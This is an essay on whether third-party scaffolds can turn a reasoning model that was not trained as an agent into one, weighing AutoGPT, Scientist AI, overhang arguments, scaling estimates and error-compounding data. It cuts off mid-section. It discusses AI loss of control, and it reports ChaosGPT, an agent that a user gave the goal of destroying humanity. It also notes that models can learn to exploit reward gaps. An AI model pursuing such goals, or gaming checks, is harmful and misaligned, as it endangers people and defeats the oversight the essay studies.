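# Can outsiders turn a reasoning model into an agent? Third-party scaffolding and the limits of withholding AI agency

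## What a scaffold does and what agent training does

A large language model takes in text and produces more text. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to work through a problem at length in writing before it answers. On its own, either kind only produces text. An AI agent pursues a goal through many steps, choosing actions and reacting to their results without a person directing each step. To turn a language model into an agent, someone has to write an ordinary computer program that prompts the model, runs the actions it proposes and feeds back the results. Engineers call this program a scaffold, or a harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, defines this kind of agent as a model paired with a harness, because the model alone does not determine what it can observe, which actions it may take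 or where its progress is stored.

Some researchers would prefer that developers build models that reason but do not act. In Scientist AI, a proposal from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, a model would explain the world and state how unsure it is, and people would decide what to do. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) groups this with other designs for "bounded services" and gives the safety case for them, which is that the model's abilities go into detecting problems, criticising plans and estimating uncertainty, while humans keep the authority to act and to continue acting. Another worry is that training agents by rewarding results can teach a model to exploit gaps in the reward, or in the checks on its behaviour, instead of doing what the developer meant. A developer withholds agency by improving a model's reasoning without training it for long tasks with tools,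 and perhaps without giving it the tools. Some danger remains, because a model that cannot act can still give bad advice to people who can, and those people may stop checking it.

In late 2026, the leading developers train their models to act and sell them as agents. Guo and colleagues describe how training in interactive environments moves planning, tool use, checking and error recovery into the models themselves. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* documents a kit that lets outside programmers embed the loop from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in their own applications. Withholding agency is therefore mostly a proposal, and the obvious objection is that an outsider, meaning anyone who builds on the model other than its developer, can write the scaffold. How much that matters depends on how much of the ability to act comes from the scaffold and how much from training.

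### The tool loop

The simplest scaffold is a tool loop. *Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*, a tutorial by Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues, explains how to write one, and the steps below follow its design.

Suppose a software project has a failing test and someone wants a model to repair the fault. The scaffold starts a record, a list of messages. One message instructs the model to put any command for the computer between two markers and to issue the command `exit` when finished. Another gives the goal, which is to make the test pass. The scaffold sends the record to the model and gets back text, perhaps two sentences about checking the error followed by a command, between the markers, that runs the test. At this point the command is still only text. The scaffold extracts it, runs it in a terminal and adds the output to the record, in this case an error message with a file name and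 a line number. It then sends the whole record to the model again.

On the next pass the model's command prints the file. On the pass after that, the command rewrites the faulty line, and then another runs the test again. If the test still fails, the new error message goes into the record like the old one and the cycle continues. Once the test passes, the model issues `exit` and the scaffold stops. The model keeps nothing between calls, so whatever continuity the repair has lies in the record. In outline, the program is this:

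```
record = [format_rules, goal]
while True:
    text = ask_model(record)
    record.append(text)
    command = cut_out_command(text)
    if command == "exit":
        break
    record.append(run_in_terminal(command))
```

Lieret and colleagues' working version takes about 60 lines of code. Their later refinements mostly handle failures. If the model gets the format wrong, the scaffold sends back a reminder with an example. If a command hangs, for example because it opens an interactive text editor, the scaffold stops it after a time limit and adds the error message to the record, which is meant to prompt the model to try something else.

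The same team maintains *mini-swe-agent*, a version for research use whose agent is about 100 lines of code. Its only tool is Bash, the standard command line. It does not use the tool-calling interface, the structured channel for actions that many commercial models come with, so its makers point out that it runs with any model. A developer who tried to withhold agency by removing that interface would hardly slow anyone down, because a command is only text and the outsider's program can pick it out.

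Using Google's Gemini 3 Pro, *mini-swe-agent* reached 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks that human annotators checked for solvability. Lieret and colleagues put this only a few percentage points below highly optimised agents. Nobody claims to have withheld agent training from Gemini 3 Pro, so the score shows how little code a capable model needs, but not how the model became capable. Its developers recall that in 2024 they put great effort into special tools and interfaces for agents, and that a year later better models had made much of this unnecessary. Models may have become better at reasoning in general, in which case a model without agent training would benefit too. Alternatively, developers may have trained the relevant habits into their models, in which case it would not.

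The simple loop works less well on longer tasks, mainly because the record keeps growing and a model can read only a limited amount at once. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a Chinese open model, reports that in one evaluation a fifth or more of the test cases exceeded the model's limit of 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Richer scaffolds therefore add memory. OpenHands, an open framework for building agents, condenses the history when it gets long, and analyses each proposed action for safety before running it. Other scaffolds keep plans, logs and checkpoints in files outside the record and retrieve them when relevant.

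Scaffolds also commonly have the model write a plan first, then carry out the steps and check them. They may hand parts of the job to sub-agents, each with its own record and sometimes a different model. AutoGPT is an early open-source example. A scaffold can also ask for several candidate actions, or run several complete attempts, and keep the best. This works only if there is a way to identify the best candidate. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) draws this condition from earlier research on repeated sampling. A failing test is a ready-made check, but many tasks, such as deciding whether a market report is sound, don't come with one.

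Researchers use "elicitation" to mean any work on prompts, tools, scaffolds or further training that aims to get the best performance out of a model.

### Reasoning training and agent training

The loop runs the same way however the model was trained. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* states explicitly that the boundary between model and program depends on how people run the system, and that a model with any training history can fill the model's role. Training changes the quality of the text the model returns after dozens of passes through the loop.

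Reasoning training and agent training both use reinforcement learning, but they differ in what they score. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, some procedure scores them, and training adjusts the model's weights (its numerical parameters) to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

The company DeepSeek published an unusually full account of reasoning training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question, the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote 16 responses. Simple rules scored each one on whether the final answer was correct and whether it followed the required format, and nothing scored the reasoning in between. The training then compared each response with its siblings. If $r_i$ is the score of response $i$, its advantage is

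$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

and the weights move towards responses with a positive advantage and away from the rest. To take a made-up case that ignores the format score, if 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Over the course of training, the model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also began to check its own work and to try alternative approaches, though nobody had shown it how.

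Each episode in this training consisted of one question and one response, even for programming problems. A compiler could run the model's code against test cases, and the results went into the score, but the model could not read the error messages and try again.

Agent training puts the model inside the loop and scores how the whole thing turns out. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, write the two objectives side by side. For training on single responses, the goal is to choose weights $\theta$ that maximise

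$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\,r(a)\,\big]$$

that is, the average score $r$ of a response $a$ from the model $\pi_\theta$. For agent training it is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Here $\tau$ is a whole episode of $T$ steps, $s_t$ is the state of the environment at step $t$, $a_t$ is the model's action at that step, $R$ is the reward, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An action may now change the environment, and the model receives only the part of the result that its commands print. Some designs reward progress along the way, but often $R$ is zero until the end. In *AgentGym-RL* (2025), the environment returns one score between 0 and 1 after the last turn, and *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) likewise rewards only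 success at the end of the episode.

For the failing test, this would mean letting the model issue its forty commands and scoring only whether the test passes afterwards. It is then hard to tell which commands contributed to the result. *Agent-R1* (2025), a training framework, stores each exchange with the environment as a separate unit so that feedback can apply to single steps. Li and Wang (2025), in *DeepAgent*, assign credit specifically to the stretches of text that call a tool. They also have a language model imitate the outside services during training, so they don't have to call the real ones thousands of times.

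*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* lists skills a model might learn this way that it would not learn from answering questions: choosing tools, knowing when to stop, deciding what to keep in memory and recovering from errors. Otherwise, a scaffold would have to handle all of these by rule.

Recovery from mistakes is probably the easiest effect of agent training to see. A model that has learned from written records of human work has mostly read what people produced when things went reasonably well. Its own mistakes put it in situations those records rarely cover, where it is more likely to make another. Even rare errors add up over a long task. If each step went right 99% of the time and no error could be undone, a hundred steps would all go right only about 37% of the time. In agent training, the model encounters the situations its own mistakes create, and it earns a reward from there only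 when it recovers.

Managing a long record is similar, since a model that loses track of what it has already tried will tend to fail at tasks that depend on remembering it. The system's design can solve part of this problem. Li and Wang's agent, for example, compresses past interactions into separate memories to keep errors from accumulating.

Even current agents don't always know when to stop. Rodionov ran OpenAI's coding agent Codex with two prompts that differed only in an instruction encouraging it to stop and report when it got into difficulty. A small script then resumed the conversation with a reminder of the goal and no advice about the task. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar visual games, this raised mean scores by between 1.37 and 7.29 percentage points across four combinations of model and effort setting. It also used more computation, and Rodionov could not determine how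 much of the gain came from better use of information and how much from the extra inference. On practical command-line tasks, the effect was small and mixed. A scaffold can therefore still improve performance after agent training, at least in some settings.

The two kinds of training overlap more than the formulas suggest. Zhang and colleagues classify DeepSeek-R1's reward as single-response, while Guo and colleagues cite the same work as an example of training agent-like behaviour into a model, because it makes multi-step reasoning and self-checking trainable. Both descriptions are fair. A model that has learned to check its own algebra may also be better at interpreting error messages from a terminal. If so, a developer who skips agent training but trains heavily on reasoning will still get some agency, though how far the habit of checking carries over is an empirical question.

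### What an outsider can change

An outsider's options depend on how they get access to the model. With API access, the outsider sends text to a model on the developer's servers and receives text back. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues explain that the model developer broadly sets what the model can do and how it behaves, while the party that builds a product on top writes the standing instructions, connects the model's output to tools and provides the interface. An API customer can therefore build every part of a scaffold, including memory, planning, sub-agents and repeated attempts. The customer can't change the weights unless the developer offers fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data or tasks. Shavit and colleagues treat a customer who fine-tunes a model as sharing the role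 of model developer, which seems right, since that customer is changing the model itself.

DeepSeek released the R1 models with open weights, which means anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters. DeepSeek cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded. Anyone with the weights can build the same scaffolds as an API customer and, with enough computing power, tasks and skill, can also attempt the agent training that the developer left out. A scaffold helps with this training because running an agent in it produces the episodes needed to train one. *mini-swe-agent* recommends its own scaffold for this use, to people who are fine-tuning a model and don't want it to depend on one elaborate scaffold.

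A developer who wants to withhold agency therefore has three things to hold back: tools, agent training and access. They are easy to confuse, but some would be harder than others for an outsider to make up for.

Holding back tools means shipping a model with no web browser, code execution or tool-calling interface. This restricts little beyond the developer's own product, because anyone who can send the model text and run a program can replace most of what is missing with the 60 lines above. Holding back agent training is a more serious obstacle, because the loop doesn't teach a model to recover from its mistakes. An outsider has to compensate with prompts and outside checks, or do the training. Holding back access means keeping the weights private, choosing who may use the API, or offering the model only inside a product the developer controls. Designs for bounded services depend on restricted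 access more than it might appear. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes these designs as restricting a model's channels for action and, at the limit, removing them, but a text channel becomes a channel for action once somebody executes the text.

Agency also comes in degrees. Shavit and colleagues measure it by how complex a system's goals and environment are, how well it adapts to the unexpected and how little supervision it needs. They add that better general performance may "unlock" the ability to act as an agent in some contexts. Latent agency is an ability to act over many steps that a model wasn't trained for but shows once someone scaffolds it. It can be hard to detect in advance. A clumsy scaffold can make a model look like a worse agent than it is, and a small repair to the interface can then greatly improve its performance. The strength of the objection to withholding agency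 therefore depends on how much of the gap left by skipping agent training an outsider can close.

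## The case that outside scaffolding undoes the developer's choice

People who think that withholding agency won't work don't have to believe that a reasoning model is already an agent. They only have to believe that somebody else will make it into one. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. A model that reasons well can say what to do next in pursuit of a goal.
2. The loop that carries out its answers is cheap to write and publicly available.
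3. Among the many people with access to the model, at least one will build the loop.
4. The resulting system is close enough to a trained agent to carry the risks that the developer hoped to avoid.

If all four are true, a developer who withholds agent training gives up a more useful product and gets little safety in return.

Hardly anyone disputes that a good reasoner can propose a next step, since people ask chatbots for one every day. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the Scientist AI proposal, says that even a language model that has only learned to predict human text can do this. A program can put a goal into the prompt at every turn, and the model's continuation is then a sample of what a person with that goal would presumably have written. No one seriously disputes that the loop is easy to write either, since 60 lines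 of code are enough.

The claim that someone will build it rests on numbers. Suppose that each person with access has a one in a thousand chance of wrapping the model in a loop and giving it a dangerous goal, and that they all decide independently. With $n$ people, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^n$$

If each person with access to a model independently has a 0.1% chance of turning it into an agent, the chance that at least one succeeds is more than 99.99% for 10,000 people and about 2% for 20. I made these figures up, but they show why success is nearly certain for a model open to the public and much less likely for one that a developer offers to a short list of customers. Whether one builder is enough to cause harm depends on the harm. One is enough if the worry is that a single system escapes human control or helps someone attack a power grid, but a few hobbyists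 won't cause thousands of companies to hand their decisions to machines.

The main disagreement is over whether a scaffolded reasoning model is close enough to a trained agent. Sceptics can accept that a loop around a reasoning model produces something that acts, but deny that it acts well over hundreds of steps. The other side can reply that a strong enough reasoner could be dangerous even as a clumsy agent. The two sides may also have different risks in mind. Developers withhold agency partly to avoid whatever goals a model picks up when they reward it for results, and an outsider's scaffold does not obviously put such goals into the weights.

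### The concession in the Scientist AI proposal

Bengio and colleagues raise this objection to their own design, Scientist AI, which would be further from an agent than any chatbot. It would take a question and a candidate answer, and return the probability that the answer is right. It would have no lasting goals and keep nothing from one query to the next. Even so, they write, a user could turn it into an agent, deliberately or by accident, with a program that repeatedly queries it about what an agent would do to achieve some goal and then executes the answers. If the program also fed new observations back in, the system could become aware of its own situation.

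A sketch makes this concrete. Let $g$ be the user's goal and $h_t$ the record of everything that has happened up to step $t$. For each candidate action $a$, the program asks for a probability, and it then carries out

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \; P(\text{a competent agent pursuing } g \text{ would do } a \mid h_t)$$

which is the action with the highest probability. It adds the result to the record and asks again. The candidates could come from an ordinary language model. They could also come from Scientist AI itself, since one design in the paper would have it generate answers in proportion to their probability. Every answer along the way would be an honest prediction about a hypothetical agent.

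The user could also ask how likely $g$ is to come about if someone does $a$. This would be more worrying in a system that predicts better than people do, because the program would choose whatever works instead of being limited to copying what a known kind of agent would do.

The concession is awkward because of how the paper defines agency. Bengio and colleagues describe three "pillars": intelligence, affordances (the ability to act in the world) and goal-directedness. They argue that a system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, and that removing any one would deal with most of the risk of losing control. Scientist AI would have very limited affordances and no goal-directedness. The user's program restores both, since the terminal provides the affordances, the query contains the goal, and the record serves as the persistent state that they say a goal-directed system needs.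 The developer could then withhold only intelligence, which the proposal is meant to preserve.

In reply, the paper proposes a guardrail that would block risky questions and answers, and stresses that technical measures will not be enough without laws and international agreements. The passage accepts that a reasoning model can be turned into an agent, but does not estimate how capable that agent would be.

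### Why someone would bother

The idea of a powerful AI that only advises is older than language models. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, introduced it as "tool AI" in 2011. His example was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one but does not drive the car. In his account, a tool and an agent can both start by working out which action would best achieve some result. The tool then displays that action, while the agent executes it. Karnofsky saw this as a reason for optimism because programmers could leave out the second step, but it can just as easily be read as a reason for pessimism because outsiders could add that step back.

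The best-known reply is an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Its economic argument is that people who check and carry out an AI's advice slow it down. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, even an infinitely fast algorithm can at most double the system's speed. As the algorithm improves, the human accounts for a larger share of the remaining delay, and the temptation to remove the human grows. Gwern also points to chess played by teams of humans and computers, where grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By around 2007, the humans' mistakes increasingly decided the games.

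This supports the claim that somebody will build the loop, and suggests that the builders will mostly be ordinary businesses rather than vandals. But the essay also argues that agents end up more intelligent than tools, because a system that acts can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem. If so, a model that never acted during training has missed something that wrapping it in a loop afterwards does not supply. The essay is cited against tool AI, but it therefore also gives some support to those who doubt that a scaffolded reasoner comes close to a trained agent. Gwern adds, however, that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, could imitate agents quite well after learning only from text. People wrote that text while pursuing their own goals, so a model that learns to predict it also learns something about acting.

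*Tools want to become agents*, a short post from the same debate, describes another way the loop could arise. Suppose someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they have. Those resources include the AI itself, which may well be the most useful of them, so the best plan could be to run the AI as an agent. A user who had never thought of building a scaffold might then get the idea, and perhaps the code, from the model.

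### The overhang

*The Agency Overhang*, a post from the spring of 2023, argues that withholding agency might even make things worse if outsiders can add it later. It defines agency as the ability to produce and carry out complex plans, such as running a software company. GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, was already better than people at several kinds of short mental task, but poor at anything that took many steps. The post calls this gap an overhang. The fear is that something will close the gap within weeks or months, and a system everyone regards as harmless will become dangerous before anyone adjusts.

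In the post's account, either scaffolding or a new training method could close the gap, and the danger is the same either way. But some features of scaffolding make a sudden change more likely. According to the post, language models have a lot of latent planning ability, which a scaffold can draw out. People were also writing scaffolds to accept any model, so an outsider could refine one on a weak model and switch to a stronger model the day it came out. A developer's tests of the bare model might not reveal the danger in advance. The post gives the then-hypothetical example of a GPT-5 that poses little risk alone but shows dangerous capabilities inside a powerful scaffold.

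A model that is good at programming could also improve its own scaffold without an expensive training run. People were already trying this in 2023. According to the post, it was unclear how far scaffolding could go in general, but these attempts were unlikely to achieve much because scaffolded models were still far worse than human programmers.

People who accept the argument disagree about what to do about the gap. *The Agency Overhang* recommends that developers stop training more powerful models for now and prevent customers from fine-tuning existing ones to work better in agent scaffolds. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, a later post, suggests nearly the opposite. It expects people to build goal-directed agents whatever anyone recommends. Those agents will be able to consult any planning and forecasting models that already exist, so improving these models would make the agents more dangerous.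 It might therefore be better to speed up research on agents and slow down work on planners, so that agents arrive while the models they can consult are still weak.

I think an agent that consults the reasoning model as an adviser is the more serious problem for withholding, because the outsider then doesn't have to turn the reasoning model into an agent at all. To repair a failing test, for example, a weaker open model with agent training could run the commands, read the files and keep track of what it had tried. It would send the stronger model a question only when it needed a diagnosis or a plan, so the stronger model would need none of the habits that agent training teaches. The weaker model would still have to notice when it was stuck and describe the situation accurately, so the pair would probably fall short of a strong model with agent training, though it's hard to say in advance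 by how much.

The overhang argument has never had a clean test. It predicts a jump when someone adds agency to a model that has long gone without it, but the leading developers trained their own models to act, so they never let a large gap build up.

### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

Outsiders were quick to build the loop in the spring of 2023. On 30 March, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards published AutoGPT. The user gave it a goal, and it had the model plan the tasks and carry them out, with a web browser among its tools. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, built a similar program called BabyAGI with help from GPT-4 itself. Both needed only ordinary access to OpenAI's models.

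AutoGPT became the top trending project on GitHub in April. The business press had noticed by 15 April, when *Fortune* published Jeremy Kahn's *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (2023).

One user had already given the program a destructive goal. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, ChaosGPT was a modified AutoGPT that ran the older GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's official API. The Indian news site The Quint lists its five goals, which included destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality. The user also switched on a "continuous mode", despite a warning that it could "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize". *The Agency Overhang* claims that someone set a goal of this kind within a day of AutoGPT's release. The YouTube video of ChaosGPT dates from 5 April,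 six days after the release, but the difference hardly affects the argument.

ChaosGPT achieved almost nothing. It made a plan to find the most destructive weapons available and ran a few Google searches, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2*. Vice's *Someone asked an autonomous AI to destroy humanity* reported that it could do little more than use Google and tweet.

People with sensible goals did not get much further. The Center for AI Safety noted that AutoGPT and similar programs struggled with long-term planning and repeated their mistakes. Users complained that AutoGPT went off on tangents, got stuck in loops and left work unfinished. The more favorable reports were about jobs like market research, which GPT-4 could mostly do when asked directly.

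The episode supports the claims that the loop is easy to build and that someone will build it, including someone who gives it harmful instructions. It also shows that a scaffold was not enough to make a capable agent out of the models of early 2023. Neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 had gone through the long reasoning training that came later, or through training on long tasks with tools, and both could read only a short record at once. AutoGPT's failures therefore fit two explanations. Someone who believes in scaffolding can say that the models were too weak, and that a modern reasoning model would do much better in the same loop. Someone who believes in training can say that a model that has never had to recover from its own mistakes is likely to go off on tangents and repeat itself.

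Open scaffolds such as OpenHands, which began in 2024, have since become much more useful. OpenCode is a coding agent that runs in a terminal and works with models from many companies. OpenClaw, which spread rapidly in early 2026, runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. People now give programs like these real work, which they could rarely do with AutoGPT.

The popularity of these frameworks is good evidence that outsiders will build and share scaffolds and connect them to whatever model works best. But the frameworks mostly run models whose developers have trained them to act, so their success, like *mini-swe-agent*'s high score with Gemini 3 Pro, is weak evidence that scaffolding can turn a model without agent training into an agent.

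### How much an enhancement was worth in 2023

The best-known attempt to put a number on what outsiders can add came out in December 2023. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed techniques that people apply to a model after its initial training. These techniques improve different benchmarks by different amounts, so the survey converts each improvement into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Take a model trained with an amount of computation $C$, and measure its performance with the enhancement. Then estimate $C'$, the amount of computation that would produce a model with the same performance and no enhancement. The gain is

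$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

so a gain of 5 means that the enhancement helped as much as training with five times the computation.

Davidson and colleagues' example for agents uses a scaffold called LATS (Language Agent Tree Search). When LATS works on a programming problem, the model writes code, tests it and reviews what went wrong. The scaffold keeps a tree of the attempts and uses the test results and the model's judgements to decide which branch to pursue. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-3.5 in this scaffold did better than GPT-4 with a simple prompt containing a few solved examples. They estimate that GPT-4 took about 10 times as much computation to train, so the scaffold helped as much as a more than tenfold increase in training computation. LATS involved no further training, but it used about 80 times as much computation to answer each problem.

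According to Epoch AI's summary of the same title, some enhancements offer gains equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training computation, at less than 1% of the cost. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, worked on the survey with several other organisations. If a few people with a small budget can improve a model as much as its developer would by using five times more training computation, what the developer leaves out looks much less important.

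The figure is weaker evidence for scaffolding than it appears, because the survey also covers prompts, ways of choosing among many answers, better training data and fine-tuning. Toolformer, for example, is a small model fine-tuned to call a calculator, a search engine and other tools, and training a model to use tools is part of what a developer withholds. Its gain was more than 20 on some benchmarks, but its translations did not improve significantly even though it had access to a translation system. LATS is the only scaffold in the survey's summary table with an estimated gain. That gain was about 400 on a question-answering benchmark, but the estimate is based on two data points, and the survey describes it as very uncertain.

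Most scaffolds have no estimate because the bare model could not do the task at all, so there was nothing to compare. This supports the view that scaffolding matters. In one project described in the survey, Boiko and colleagues connected several instances of GPT-4 to laboratory equipment. Given a single instruction, such as to synthesise ibuprofen, the system could search the web, work out a procedure and write the code to run a liquid-handling robot. In another project, an agent called Voyager learned to play Minecraft by writing small programs for particular actions, saving some of them and combining them into more complex ones. The saved programs were stored in a library outside the model, so the scaffold took over some of the learning that would otherwise have to happen in training.

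These results all come from models from 2023 or earlier, and the numbers do not carry over to current ones. Asking a model to think step by step originally produced a gain of about 9 on some benchmarks, but Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains on newer models. Reasoning models now write out their steps without a special prompt, so an outsider can no longer add most of that improvement. Other gains may have grown, since they also note that many enhancements only start to work once a model is large enough. I would not assume that a scaffold is worth 10 times the training computation today, or that it is worth nothing.

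A benchmark score also does not show directly how close a scaffolded reasoner is to a trained agent. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) points out that agent benchmarks typically measure reasoning, tool choice and completion rates, which mixes up intelligence with agency. A strong reasoner that found the fault in a program at once and passed the test in five steps would get the same score as a trained agent that took forty steps and recovered from several mistakes. The score would not show how the reasoner would cope with a task where the first five steps fail.

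Given this uncertainty, Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, in which protective measures are applied before a model reaches the level of capability that people currently consider hazardous. A developer who withholds agent training would then judge the model by what it might later do with a good scaffold, as well as by what it can do on release day.

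## The case that working agents have to be trained

People who doubt that scaffolding is enough can agree that outsiders will build the loop within days of a model's release. They doubt that the model will keep working well after the first few passes. A loop lets a model act repeatedly, but the fortieth action is only useful if the model has kept track of the first thirty-nine and detected which of them went wrong. On this view, a model learns to do that mainly through agent training, and if a developer skips that training, an outsider can't make up for it with 60 lines of code.

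A programmer can partly make up for the missing habits by writing rules into the scaffold, but has to foresee each kind of failure. For example, a prompt can tell the model to check its work, and a few lines of code can interrupt it when it issues the same command three times. Telling a model to check its work is also easier than making it good at checking.

Developers' spending on agent training is indirect evidence that working agents have to be trained. This training is expensive, and developers would have less reason to pay for it if a good scaffold worked as well.

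### A disagreement from 2023

In the summer of 2023, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in a post that people should share more of what they learn about language models and the agents built from them, partly because he thought scaffolded agents were comparatively safe. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the post appeared, disagreed in the comments about where capable agents would come from.

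Habryka expected developers to train agents end to end, with reinforcement learning in complicated environments. He said AutoGPT did not work. He had also been looking for a task where splitting the work among separate model calls beat a single good prompt, and he knew of no example that wasn't contrived.

Christiano guessed that end-to-end optimisation would make at most a marginal difference, probably smaller than that made by the training on human preferences that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. He expected more from written-out reasoning and tools. He gave a 50% chance that splitting up tasks would help about as much as written-out reasoning did.

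A third commenter answered Habryka's challenge with Voyager, a Minecraft agent that ran on GPT-4. The commenter pointed out that Voyager did much better than AutoGPT, and that Voyager's makers had tested the parts of the scaffold separately and found that they mattered. *Voyager* (2023) presents the system as a starting point for generalist agents "without tuning the model parameters". The commenter accepted that a trained agent could be better, but expected that for many tasks somebody would build a passable scaffold before anyone paid for the training.

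In reply to a commenter's example, Habryka wondered whether people were building elaborate scaffolds only because they had no access to the weights. He thought that if OpenAI wanted to solve the same problem, it would do a lot of reinforcement learning and then add a simple scaffold that mattered much less.

Three years later, Habryka's forecast looks most accurate as a description of what developers did. They train their models in interactive environments, and simple scaffolds such as *mini-swe-agent* have replaced the elaborate interfaces of 2024. Christiano's "at most marginal" is hard to reconcile with the effort developers now put into this training, although its effect on any particular model is difficult to isolate. He was more accurate in predicting that trained agents would still reason in steps people can follow and use tools through human interfaces. Today's coding agents mostly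 type ordinary commands into a terminal.

The commenter was roughly right about the order of events, at least in software. If a developer withholds agent training, outsiders who only have API access are limited to building elaborate scaffolds. Voyager shows that they can make some progress this way, but Minecraft is a forgiving environment. A program that fails there usually wastes little more than time, and people have written so much about the game that GPT-4's training probably covered most of what the task required.

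### Why small error rates matter

Suppose a task has $n$ steps, the model gets each step right with probability $p$ independently of the others, and nothing can repair a mistake. The chance of completing the task is

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

For 100 steps, raising $p$ from 0.99 to 0.999 lifts the chance of success from about 37% to about 90%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the longest task that a model completes with probability $s$:

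$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

If errors are independent and any error fails the task, a model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, that rises to about 693 steps. The second model can handle tasks ten times as long, even though the two would score almost the same on a test of single steps.

Recovering from mistakes has the same effect as making fewer of them. If an agent notices and undoes a share $r$ of its errors, the rate of uncorrected errors falls from $1-p$ to $(1-p)(1-r)$. A model that is right 99% of the time and repairs nine in ten mistakes therefore does about as well as one that is right 99.9% of the time and repairs none, ignoring the extra steps repairs take. If agent training teaches recovery, an outsider who skips that training could lose most of the model's useful range.

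The formula also supports the opposite view, because better reasoning raises $p$ too, and a developer who withholds agency keeps improving the model's reasoning. Each new generation could then handle longer tasks in the same simple loop without agent training.

In practice, $p$ doesn't stay constant over a task. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge, so only its length made it hard. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Qwen3-32B, an open model that answered here without writing out its reasoning, was almost perfect on the first turn. Within 15 turns, its chance of having made no mistakes had fallen below 50%.

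To find out why, they edited the record so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models coped better with the record's length, but the errors still made them less accurate. This is probably because a model trained to continue text tends to follow a record full of mistakes with another mistake. Prompting the models to verify their own answers did not completely fix the problem. On the training view, this sort of failure is why AutoGPT tended to get stuck in loops.

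However, reasoning training was enough to remove the effect. Versions of Qwen3 trained with reinforcement learning to think before answering stayed accurate even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. In a separate test of how many additions a model could do in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 managed only a few when it answered directly, while DeepSeek-R1 managed over 100. R1's published reasoning training scored single responses, so practice inside a tool loop probably doesn't explain the difference. This counts against the view that only agent training can keep a model on course, because a developer who withholds agency would still train the model to reason.

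The result doesn't settle the question, because the test supplied the plan and had no environment that a mistake could damage. The reasoning models' written thoughts didn't refer to their earlier answers, so they seem to have ignored their mistakes instead of repairing them. Deleting the history also helped ordinary models, and any scaffold can do that. But if an agent has deleted the wrong file, removing that step from its history won't restore the file. Sinha and colleagues call success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long tasks in the real world.

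### Whether agents have a half-life

The best-known data on realistic tasks come from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. METR records how long each task takes skilled people, then measures how often an agent succeeds at tasks of different lengths. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the horizon for an 80% success rate was four to six times shorter than for 50%.

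The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for this drop. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, where a minute means a minute of human working time. If $h$ is its time horizon, its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

which is the formula for radioactive decay, with $h$ as the half-life. An agent that has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work then has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its best model at the time, at 59 minutes. Under the half-life model, the 80% horizon would be about 19 minutes, against METR's measured 15. The horizon for 99% reliability would be less than a minute.

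Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that tasks consist of many steps, any of which can make the whole attempt fail, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. Human success rates fell more slowly as tasks got longer. People succeeded at about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would imply about 6% success at twelve hours, but their success rate was still above 20%. This may be because people are better at correcting their mistakes. Ord also noted that the human data mix people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

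In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a curve that lets the failure rate change during a task:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}}$$

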